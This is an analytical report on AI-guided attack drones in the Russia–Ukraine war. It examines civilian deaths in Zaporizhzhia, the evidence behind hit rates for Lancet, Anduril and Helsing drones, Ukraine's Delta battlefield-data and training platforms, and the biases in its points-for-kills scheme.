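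The best-documented civilian deaths were caused by a Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 Russia attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, with about six Molniya drones, which look like model aeroplanes. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station and left it to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Kateryna Bondar, who wrote both CSIS studies, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance killed civilians.

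The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to steer around a building near the petrol station and exploded. The known technical failure was therefore in navigation, and the case provides no evidence of how well the software recognised propane tanks. People had already chosen a civilian petrol station as the destination. If the software had worked perfectly, the drone would have blown up the tanks, perhaps killing more people.

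Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that the targets have included petrol stations and military recruitment centres. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, believes that the developers trained the software in virtual reality. If he is right, Russia may have gone from simulation to an inhabited city, where conditions almost certainly differed from those in training and other people bore the consequences.

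Some experts told Kramer that AI could make weapons safer, because shells and unguided bombs fall without any check on what is below. That argument could apply to a drone that breaks off its attack when it recognises a civilian, but it does not apply to one trained to look for propane tanks at petrol stations.

### Lancet videos and V2U wreckage

Russia's most prominent guided drone is the Lancet, a winged aircraft that circles over an area before diving at a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Lancet-3 received machine vision in mid to late 2023. Ukraine announced in February 2024 that it would build something similar, and showed drones with machine vision the following month. In June 2024, Russian developers tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target, and they announced serial production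 in May 2025.

Most public knowledge of the Lancet's results comes from videos that Russian units and their supporters choose to publish. Russia claims a hit rate of about 78%, which Ruzic used to argue that combat produces better weapons, but that figure could be too high if units publish misses less often than hits. At that rate, a collection of 2,800 published strikes would contain 2,184 hits and 616 misses. If the units published every hit but only one miss in four, they missed 2,464 times, and the true hit rate was 47%. Nobody outside the Russian army knows how many misses go unpublished, so the videos are consistent with a wide range of true hit rates.

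Once analysts have removed duplicates and checked the locations, a collection like this still gives a minimum number of hits. It can also show which kinds of equipment Russia attacks with the Lancet, and in which months and sectors. It cannot isolate the effect of machine vision, because strikes from before mid-2023 came from drones without it and a video seldom reveals whether a pilot or software controlled the final approach. Nor can it reliably establish precision, because a good decoy looks like a real gun and the video often ends at impact.

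Wreckage provides another kind of evidence. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia was using a drone called the V2U in the Sumy region, and that it searched for and selected targets by itself (summarised in OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine*, 2025). TechSpot adds that the V2U carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia, on a Chinese-made board. The computer alone does not prove that the drone chose its own targets, because it could also run software for navigation or lock-on. Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses, uses the same kind of computer to process images.

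The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with a pilot, and none of the six was transmitting. The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the drone that killed the three civilians, according to Ukrainian officials. Investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it was supposed to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two other drones contained its product. But Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, so the public has only the officials' account of what was in it.

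Investigators are also more likely to recover an intact computer from a drone that failed to explode, so wreckage overrepresents failures just as published videos overrepresent hits. Neither provides a hit rate. The unencrypted software could be more useful. If Ukrainian engineers can get it to run, they can test it on pictures of known objects and calculate the Russian weapon's precision and recall. Neither army has published those figures for any of its own weapons.

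## Foreign drones tried out in Ukraine

Foreign drone makers publicise their results in Ukraine more readily than either army does, because they want to sell the same drones to other governments. Two of the best known, Anduril from the United States and Helsing from Germany, have also had failures there become public. Helsing's HX-2 has been scored both on test ranges and at the front, and its first front-line scores were far lower.

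### What "battle-tested" covers

Some buyers insist on seeing a drone work in combat. In June 2024 Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the American company Shield AI, had a drone fly within 1,000 metres of jammers in Ukraine, and the jammers had no effect on it. Sceptics in NATO and the United States still expected it to fail like every drone before it, and they demanded a trial against the enemy, according to GovExec (2024). Tseng said the drone also succeeded at the front, and a Ukrainian operator backed up his account.

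Success in Ukraine helps to sell drones. The Modern War Institute notes that Anduril began selling a new autonomous drone after successful tests in Ukraine in October 2024. The next month the Pentagon picked another Anduril drone, the Ghost X, for Replicator, its programme to field cheap autonomous systems quickly. Defense One's *Newest Replicator drones proven on battlefields of Ukraine* (2024) cites a source who said that Ukrainians had used the Ghost X since the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. But an Anduril spokesperson later said that the Ghost X reached the front in December 2023. The source had credited it with the earlier service of the original Ghost, which struggled against Russian jamming.

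Nobody has set a minimum number of flights for calling a drone "battle-tested".

### The "Test in Ukraine" scheme

Brave1, the Ukrainian state platform that gives grants to start-ups, opened its "Test in Ukraine" scheme to foreigners in July 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that allied countries could send prototypes of attack drones, naval drones, jammers and AI products. In the first two weeks 45 companies applied, including some from Australia, North America, Taiwan and the UK, according to DSEI Gateway. Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) reported that hundreds had applied and dozens were testing by May 2026.

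A company first needs a permit. It can then send its own staff, who make changes on the spot, or brief Brave1 online and let Ukrainian specialists run the trial. In the second case, Brave1 writes the company a report with performance data and comments from soldiers, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State.

Descriptions differ on how close to combat the trials are. UNITED24 Media advertised both tests in "Ukrainian combat zones" and test ranges in "near-combat conditions". According to Business Insider, companies start on a proving ground, and only some receive data from the front. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said companies can afterwards describe their products as tested in Ukraine and, in some cases, as combat-proven. Buyers therefore can't assume that anyone tried to jam or shoot down a drone described as "tested in Ukraine".

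The scheme makes sense as a way to improve a product. The British start-up Occam found that its AI software worked in early tests but that the European-made drones carrying it did not suit the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and the software now runs on their drones. But a buyer has different needs from an engineer and would normally have to ask the seller for Brave1's report. A foreign defence ministry could make receiving the full report a condition of purchase.

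Such a report also goes out of date. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months, and that he could think of only one Western company able to keep up.

### Anduril's Ghost and Altius

Anduril sent about 40 Ghosts, reconnaissance drones that look like small helicopters, to Ukraine early in the war, long before the scheme existed. Four people told Reuters that this first model struggled with Russian electronic warfare. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* also cites a person with direct knowledge, who said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. That is probably true, but testing the drones on a range with a jammer could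 have exposed the fault before Anduril sent them to Ukraine.

Anduril redesigned the drone as the Ghost X, and says the new model met its standards both in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. In January 2025 a Ghost spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany that included the Ghost X. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the problem. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's defence, including a claim that one brigade "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without the Ghost X. That figure compares a brigade that had the drone with units that didn't, so it doesn't show how often the drone fails.

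In 2023 Anduril sent Ukraine about 100 Altius drones, which are winged and can carry a camera or a warhead. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they lost their radio links and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. In March 2025 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said they had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". Both accounts could be true, because a few hits on expensive air-defence systems could add up to that much even if most of the drones missed. Neither the SBU nor Anduril has published the number of launches.

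In its reply to the critical coverage, Anduril wrote that the Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. It did not give a separate rate for the Altius.

The same month that Luckey spoke, Britain announced a £30 million contract to send Altius drones to Ukraine for use in the Black Sea. The British defence ministry says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with them. Anduril may have fixed the drone, or the navy may have found an easier job for it. Launch and hit counts from both users would help settle this.

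Two more Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. The Pentagon announced a further Altius purchase worth up to $50 million on the day of the Air Force demonstration. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote, arguing that engineers learn from failures. This is a good defence of a developmental test, but Anduril was also describing the Altius as battle-ready and had begun delivering it to Taiwan.

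### Helsing's HF-1 and HX-2

Helsing signed a deal in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 attack drones, which it developed with the Ukrainian company Terminal Autonomy. It had delivered 1,950 by July 2025, according to the Odessa Journal. About 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's stores in November 2025, according to a German defence ministry presentation seen by Bloomberg and summarised by Kyiv Post. That would be nearly 800 drones if the total delivered had not changed since July. Critics in Ukraine called the HF-1 expensive and ineffective, and the two sides were converting the rest of the order to the newer HX-2. Helsing says it had always planned this switch.

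The HF-1 seems to have improved with use. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in a drone unit near Pokrovsk, told the German broadcaster DW that the drone did poorly at first, that Helsing responded to feedback, and that it has hit more than 50% of its targets there (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

The HX-2 weighs 12 kg and can fly up to 100 km. According to the defence publisher Janes, Helsing advertised in December 2024 that the drone's onboard AI "ensures the HX-2 is immune to electronic warfare". *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) relays leaked results from an October 2025 trial at Munster, Germany, where the HX-2 reportedly hit with all 17 launches. Helsing (2026) says that the drone scored at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya.

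The first results from the front were much worse. According to the German presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s launched when Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested them. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that people familiar with the trials blamed mechanical problems with the catapult and jamming of the link to the operator. A Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry recorded hits in five of 14 missions, or 36%. Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reports that most of the failures were technical and not due to Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% hit rate to Russian jamming. The two explanations overlap, since one of the listed faults was unstable video, which jamming can cause.

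Helsing denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off. It said the unit that tested the drone had asked for more than 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved the drone for the front. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reported that Germany, which pays for Ukraine's HX-2s, planned no further order until Ukraine showed interest. But Germany later bought the HX-2 for its own army.

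In spring 2026 DW's reporter watched a crew try to fly one. At first the motor would not start, and then the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. Once it was in the air, cloud made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On their next attempt, in better weather and without the reporter present, they hit a truck.

### Which faults involved AI

Most of the reported faults would have stopped a drone that had no AI at all.

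| Drone | Reported fault | Part responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | Flight plans failed under satellite jamming | Navigation |
| Ghost X | Spin and crash | Rotor |
| Altius | Lost links | Radio |
| Altius | Missed targets | Not public |
| HX-2 | Failed launches | Catapult, motor |
| HX-2 | Unstable video | Radio link, possibly under jamming |
| HX-2 | Limited target acquisition | Camera, software or missing AI |
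| HX-2 | Cannot tell whether a target is already destroyed | AI recognition |

The HX-2s in the early trials may have lacked some or all of their AI. Helsing had promised terminal guidance, mid-flight guidance, and visual target acquisition. Kyiv Post's summary of the German presentation suggests that the components for all three were missing, while UAS Vision writes that some were. In either case, the trials could not fully test the features that set the HX-2 apart from cheaper drones. It is also unclear whether Germany is buying the version that flew in Ukraine.

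Helsing's account of the recognition software differs from what soldiers report. In July 2025 a Helsing executive told journalists, including Fiorenza (*Ukraine conflict*), that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition because it wanted to avoid hitting civilian places such as kindergartens. But the commander of the crew that DW visited said that the HX-2 identifies targets itself and the pilot confirms them. Ukraine may have changed its mind, or the executive may have meant only that Ukraine would not allow attacks without a pilot's approval.

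The commander also said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. Helsing's word "immune" could apply to the final dive, but not to the flight before it, when the pilot still has to confirm the target.

The Hornet, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, has been used much more widely than other foreign drones. Ukrainian forces launched more than 10,000 in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026). According to The Insider's *General AI*, the Hornet's neural network looks for details such as black military number plates, tracks, and the letters V and Z that Russian troops paint on vehicles, then suggests targets to the operator. If the drone loses contact, it reportedly selects a target and attacks on its own. That would go well beyond the trials in Crimea that Fedorov described,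 and seems to break the defence ministry's rule that a person must verify the target. Each Hornet costs over $10,000, so the units that launch so many presumably find them useful.

### Why the scores differ

| HX-2 trial | Hit rate | Flights | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 100% | 17 | Leaked trial results |
| Ukrainian front, by early 2026 | 36% | 14 | Ukrainian document |
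| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 88% | 17 | Press report |
| Ukraine's 59th Brigade, 2026 | About 80% | Not stated | Soldiers in a state-media film |
| Portugal, September–October 2026 | 100% | Not stated | Helsing |

Helsing told Politico that the Ukrainian sample was too small for reliable conclusions. Fourteen missions are too few to pin down the hit rate, since five hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 13% to 65%. But they are enough to show that the HX-2 did worse at the front than in the other trial, unless the two trials counted success differently. The 17 hits in 17 in the other trial imply a true rate of at least 84%, at 95% confidence, which is above the range for the front. If the HX-2 hit equally often in both places, all nine misses would fall at the front by chance only about once in 10,000 times.

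If only a quarter of the 14 drones had launched, three or four would have flown, too few for five hits. The 14 missions therefore either left out failed launches or involved a different batch from the one in the German presentation. If the launch rate and the hit rate applied to the same batch, crews who tried to launch 100 drones would get 25 into the air and hit about nine targets.

Test ranges can reproduce some of what went wrong. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a Helsing representative, that the HX-2 faced satellite-navigation jamming all the way to the target in Portugal. Germany's live-fire trials covered only the approach to the target and the warhead. The Virtus, a rival drone from the German company Stark, completed them in late August and the HX-2 in November 2026 (hartpunkt, *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne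 mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab*, 2026). The procurement office announced that both had passed, but *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) notes that it did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. Neither drone had completed its qualification, yet the army plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with them in 2027.

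### Choosing the unit, the day and the result

A combat trial can also make a drone look better than it is. Suppose six units fly 14 drones each, and the true hit rate is 50%. About three times in four, at least one unit will score nine or more hits, a hit rate of at least 64%. A maker that publishes only the best unit's score can truthfully advertise that rate.

The crew near Pokrovsk picked its day by wind, rain and cloud, so its score applies only to good weather. Helsing's staff took part in the front-line tests, giving soldiers expert help that an ordinary unit might lack. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* takes the 59th Brigade's 80% figure from a film by UNITED24 Media, whose government backers have reason to please a supplier and its German funders. The soldiers blamed the other 20% on faulty launches and lost signals. The score of 15 hits in 17 from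 Lithuania, which UNITED24 Media credits to Axios, is more useful because it includes the two misses.

Leaks can bias the evidence in the other direction. People who pass documents to journalists may favour a rival or have had a bad experience. Helsing was competing with Stark for German orders when the Ukrainian figures came out.

On 19 January 2026, Helsing announced that it had "successfully tested" the HX-2 in frontline operations. Around the end of the month, when Politico asked about the 36%, the company said of the same trials that too few drones had flown for anyone to judge. If 14 missions are too few to judge the drone, they are also too few to show that it performs well.

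The sample is probably much larger now. In October 2026 an industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year, though Defense Express analysts cited by 24 Канал warned that this is hard to verify. With 2,000 missions, Ukraine could estimate the hit rate to within about two percentage points, provided that crews also recorded failed launches. Helsing did not answer when DW asked in April for the current hit rate.

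## Ukraine's battlefield data and how developers use it

Ukraine's forces could work out hit rates for many of their drones, because crews already send video and strike reports to a single system, Delta. This battle-management software puts information from drones, satellites, sensors and scouts on a shared map. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it around 2015, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, writes that the ministry had formally extended it to all levels of the armed forces by August 2025. Developers also use Delta's video to train software that finds targets, so labelling mistakes can carry over into later weapons.

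### From a drone's camera to a new model

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian truck. The crew streams the video to Vezha, the part of Delta that collects drone footage. There, an AI platform called Avengers marks the truck as a possible target, which takes 2.2 seconds on average.

People decide whether to attack. The Insider describes two more parts of Delta that help them. Target Hub distributes targets among neighbouring units, and Mission Control holds details of each drone crew's work, such as the drone type, launch site, route and task. A crew then flies an attack drone at the truck.

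After the strike, soldiers upload video of it to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, the state platform for defence start-ups, check the claim. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos. In the case it describes, the attack drone's video cut out just before impact, and a surveillance drone filmed the result. If the specialists accept the claim, the unit earns points to spend on equipment.

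Some of the footage also goes to a team of labellers, who typically draw a box around an object, such as a truck, in selected frames and name its type. Yurii Myronenko, then deputy defence minister, said in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* that the dataset grew by thousands of videos a day in 2025. By August 2026 it held 5 million labelled frames, most of them from Delta, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would make about 56 hours of video. The labellers presumably pick frames from many flights, which makes sense because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and labelling both would add little to a model's training.

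A company that wants to train a model on these frames sends its code to Avengers Labs, a ministry platform where the training takes place. The ministry says the finished models are commonly used for terminal guidance and for missions in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

Developers have to repeat the process frequently. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that Russian troops often add cages, improvised armour or camouflage to their vehicles, and that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank altered in this way.

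The ministry gives an average time only for detection. It does not say how long the strike, Brave1's check, labelling or retraining usually takes, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a mistake at the front could lead to a better model.

### Speed, volume and accuracy

Most of the ministry's figures for its detection software measure how fast it works or how much video it handles.

| Ministry figure | Date | What it measures |
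|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds to detect an object | October 2025 | Speed |
| More than 50,000 video streams a month from fixed-wing drones | 2025 | Volume |
| More than 75,000 video streams a day carried by Delta | July 2026 | Volume |
| More than 100,000 video streams a month processed by Avengers | August 2026 | Volume |
| About 70% of enemy targets detected | October 2025 and August 2026 | Accuracy, probably recall |

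The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in an earlier announcement, *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, that Avengers detected 12,000 Russian vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week. This figure also measures volume and may include false alarms. The ministry added that the software reduces mistakes caused by tiredness, which is plausible, but it did not say by how much.

Software appears to examine only a small part of the video, based on the two volume figures from 2026. Delta carries 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million in 30 days. If Avengers processes slightly more than 100,000 of them, it examines 4% or 5% of the total, unless the ministry counts streams differently in the two announcements.

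The 70% figure is the only one that measures accuracy, and the ministry has described it in two ways. *Denys Shmyhal*, an October 2025 statement from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gave an "accuracy rate" of about 70% in identifying unique pieces of equipment. In August 2026 the ministry wrote that the system detects 70% of all enemy targets, which is recall. The ministry may have improved the software and kept the same score on a harder task, since it added night detection and now refers to all targets instead of only equipment. It may also have reused an old number.

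To measure recall, people have to mark every target in the video, including those the software missed. They can't count targets that are too well hidden for them to notice. Suppose 1,000 vehicles appear in the video, people find 900 of them, and the software finds 630 of those 900 and none of the other 100. The software's measured recall is 70%, but its true recall is 63%.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can't be calculated from the detection rate alone. If Avengers finds 700 of 1,000 vehicles and also raises 300 false alarms, its precision is 70%. With 2,100 false alarms, its precision would be 25%, and the ministry could still truthfully report that it detects 70% of targets. The October statement said that updates had "significantly reduced false detections", so the ministry apparently tracks them, but it gave no number.

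### The Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has two platforms on which companies can train military AI with combat data. One of them, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). It runs on software from Palantir, the American company that built the Maven Smart System. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it started with ordinary and thermal pictures that soldiers had collected of flying targets, including Shahed attack drones. Companies use these pictures to train and test software for interceptor drones. Only Ukrainian defence developers can apply for access, and they have to pass a security check.

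By May 2026 more than 100 companies were using the Dataroom to train over 80 models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* states that the images cover different weather conditions, times of day and sensors, and that real data significantly improve recognition accuracy. The variety lets a company check whether its model fails in fog before sending it to the front. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, called the Dataroom the place where "you can understand whether your system works". But the ministry has not published scores for any of the models.

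Avengers Labs holds the 5 million frames from Delta, and these frames also show targets on the ground. Ukraine's government opened combat data to foreign partners with a resolution in March 2026. In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Hunder describes the Dataroom as a way to share data with allies, but the main foreign agreements are for Avengers Labs.

| Country | Date in 2026 | Agreement |
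|---|---|---|
| Germany | April | Data from Delta and other systems |
| United Kingdom | August | Avengers Labs |
| Denmark | November | Avengers Labs, for the military's Defence AI Centre |

Britain says it is the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine had shared training data before, but not the platform on which it trains models. Averre reports that 92 British defence companies applied and 12 got access. While he was defence minister, Fedorov also said that Ukraine was giving corporate partners access to combat data. The Insider names Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet drone, as one of the companies that benefit.

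The British projects extend beyond drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, names Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral as firms already running pilot projects. One project turns fibre-optic cables into sensors. The first product is expected to go to a British military site, to protect bases "from protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". Nearly everyone who walks past a British base is a civilian, so a system trained on front-line data would face an extreme distribution shift. British engineers would need their own recordings of ordinary passers-by to measure how often it raises false alarms.

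### Half a million hours for American models

In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a private data-labelling firm in Virginia, began offering a collection of Ukrainian drone footage for training AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries, including the United States, can use it. The labels cover flying objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground.

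Enabled Intelligence's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from or which defence customers were using it. Large private archives of drone footage have existed for years. The Express Tribune (2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of it since 2022. There is no public evidence that Enabled Intelligence got its footage from OCHI.

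Enabled Intelligence also has a contract worth up to $708 million to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and DefenseScoop calls this work "foundational" to the agency's part of Maven. Footage from Ukrainian winters could help address Maven's old weakness in snow. But DefenseScoop does not report that the agency has bought the Ukrainian collection or used it in Maven.

Kant describes the footage as labelled and validated. Half a million hours contain 1.8 billion seconds. If people spent five seconds labelling one frame from each second, the work would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 years for one full-time worker. The company must therefore have labelled only a small selection of frames or used software for most of the job. Mistakes in software-generated labels can carry over to every model trained on them, so a buyer should ask how many labels a person has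 checked.

### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's points scheme, Army of Drones Bonus, began in late 2024. It originally awarded 6 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank, 40 for destroying one, and up to 50 for a mobile rocket launcher, according to Kabachynskyi in UNITED24 Media. The ministry raises the reward for targets it wants units to attack. Laichter's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reports that the ministry doubled the points for soldiers in September 2025, made drone operators worth twice as much as infantrymen in April 2026, and announced the fivefold reward for downing jet-powered drones on 4 December 2026. The current values are classified, according to The Washington Post.

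Units spend the points on Brave1's online marketplace, which had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026. Andrii Hrytseniuk, Brave1's chief executive, told the Post, "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The ministry also publishes a ranking of units by score.

The scheme has given Ukraine an unusually large set of battle damage assessments. In October 2026 it recorded 257,264 hits, or about 8,300 a day. Ukraine gives soldiers a reason to film the results and has people outside the unit check the videos, which is a strength, although the checks may be brief. At five minutes per hit, checking October's claims would take about 134 people working full-time.

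A hit only means that the drone struck its designated target, as Averre explains, and a hit rate can't be calculated from the total number of hits without the number of launches. The ministry's categories are also hard to compare. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* counts 820,000 reports on engagements over the year to July 2026. Yet monthly hits rose steadily from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June, which implies roughly 900,000 hits in six months, so a report and a hit must be different things.

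Crews earn nothing for misses, so they have little reason to upload them. In February 2026 Myronenko told reporters that the ministry could see all effective missions but also wanted to see "all ineffective missions", according to Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day*. He hoped Mission Control would show them within a month and a half, so the ministry could judge what it was getting for its money. By July, troops in every corps were using Mission Control, and it had replaced two paper forms. Some units also study their own failures. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026) describes a drone battalion that records every flight and, at the end of the day, reviews what did not work.

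If crews enter accurate data in Mission Control, the ministry can now compare launches with hits for each type of drone. It could use that comparison to check the claim that terminal guidance raises the success rate to 70% or 80%. So far it has published total hits.

Some successful strikes are also missing from the data, because a crew may be unable to prove a kill if its second drone loses its video feed. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says his pilots count only losses verified in Delta and that the real toll is higher (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). The verified strikes probably overrepresent clear weather and open ground, where a second drone can film.

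The reward can also affect how a crew describes what it hit. A drone operator and an infantryman may look the same on a blurred video, but the operator is worth twice as many points. The checkers can catch an exaggerated claim only if the video shows the difference. Crews have even less reason to report hitting a civilian car or their own troops, since this earns no points and could lead to an investigation. If a crew submits such a strike without realising its mistake, a checker may reject the claim. Brave1 could save rejected claims like these as examples of misidentification, but none of the public descriptions of the scheme mentions this.

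Points may also influence which targets crews choose. Soldiers made up 25% of verified targets in the two months to October 2025 and about 29% of the engagement reports in the year to July 2026. The increase is small, and the two counts may not be comparable. Hrytseniuk says Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward, which would have raised the share of soldiers even without any change in points.

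The bias is weaker in the training data because Vezha collects video from reconnaissance flights whether or not a strike follows. Labellers can therefore choose from far more than footage of scored kills.

### Civilians, friendly troops and surrendering soldiers

The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone among the objects in Avengers Labs. Its strike reports cover personnel, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones. All of these are targets. The ministry may have other labels, since it has not published its full list, but there is little public evidence of labels or reports that record mistakes.

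| Category | Public evidence that Ukraine records it |
|---|---|
| Civilians and their vehicles | No label in the ministry's lists, though ZIR's targeting module recognises civilian cars |
| Ukrainian troops | Positions on Delta's map, but no picture label in the ministry's lists |
| Surrendering soldiers | Points for captures, but no label for attempts to surrender |
| False alarms | A statement that they have fallen, without a number |
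| Near misses, such as an attack broken off just in time | None |

A model can learn to ignore civilian cars even if nobody labels them, because training usually treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background and penalises the model for flagging it. But, as with Lavender, testers cannot measure how often the model wrongly flags civilian cars unless someone has labelled those cars in the test images. The footage may also contain few civilian cars, because many civilians have fled the areas where drones film most. A model could then do well on this footage and still make many mistakes in a busy town.

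Ukrainian and Russian troops both use Soviet-designed tanks, and a camera may be unable to tell one side's from the other's. An operator can check Delta's map to see whether Ukrainian forces are nearby. The map does not help a drone that has lost its link and is choosing a target from its camera alone, unless someone loaded the positions before take-off and those forces have not moved since.

A simple label can leave out details like those in the Washington Post's account of an April 2026 strike. A drone from the Spartan Brigade, a National Guard unit, flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He noticed it only when it was almost on him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The video cut out, and a second video showed his body. The brigade submitted both videos for points. The Post could not independently verify them.

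The laws of war protect a soldier who clearly shows that he wants to surrender and does not try to escape. The description does not show whether this man was surrendering or panicking. Nobody could find the case again if its record contained only "infantry" and "killed". If records also had a label for raised hands, lawyers could review such strikes, and developers could try to build software that warns the pilot.

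The scheme rewards capture as well as destruction. DroneXL (2025) reports that using a drone to capture a Russian soldier earned 120 points, ten times the 12 for killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. This gives crews a strong reason to accept a surrender. Videos of captures would also show labellers what surrender looks like from above.

### The defence ministry's safeguards

The ministry's main safeguard on the use of force is a human operator. Myronenko said in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that software detects a target and recommends an attack, "but the decision ultimately lies with the operator". Tsvok added that the software must be able to explain its recommendations. Human control is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own description of drones that enter an area, detect a target autonomously and act on it. An operator might still approve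 each attack, but the ministry does not mention one. Tsvok also told Hunder that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down.

The rules for Avengers Labs are more detailed, and they mostly protect the data. They exclude companies that have owners or managers with Russian ties, do business in Russia, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. Developers can train on the footage but cannot copy it. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the release of data so that Russia cannot use it against soldiers still in the field. Outside firms audit the platform's security every year. These precautions are sensible, since a leak could get Ukrainians killed. But none of the rules requires a model to reach a minimum precision, or to be tested on pictures of civilians, before it goes onto a weapon.

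Manufacturers can test their products at the ministry's Iron Range, which carried out more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. In 2025 Myronenko also announced plans for a simpler procedure for authorising AI tests on the battlefield. CEPA argues that the unsettled questions about accountability and identifying targets are a reason to write rules while the technology goes into use, not to stop sharing data.

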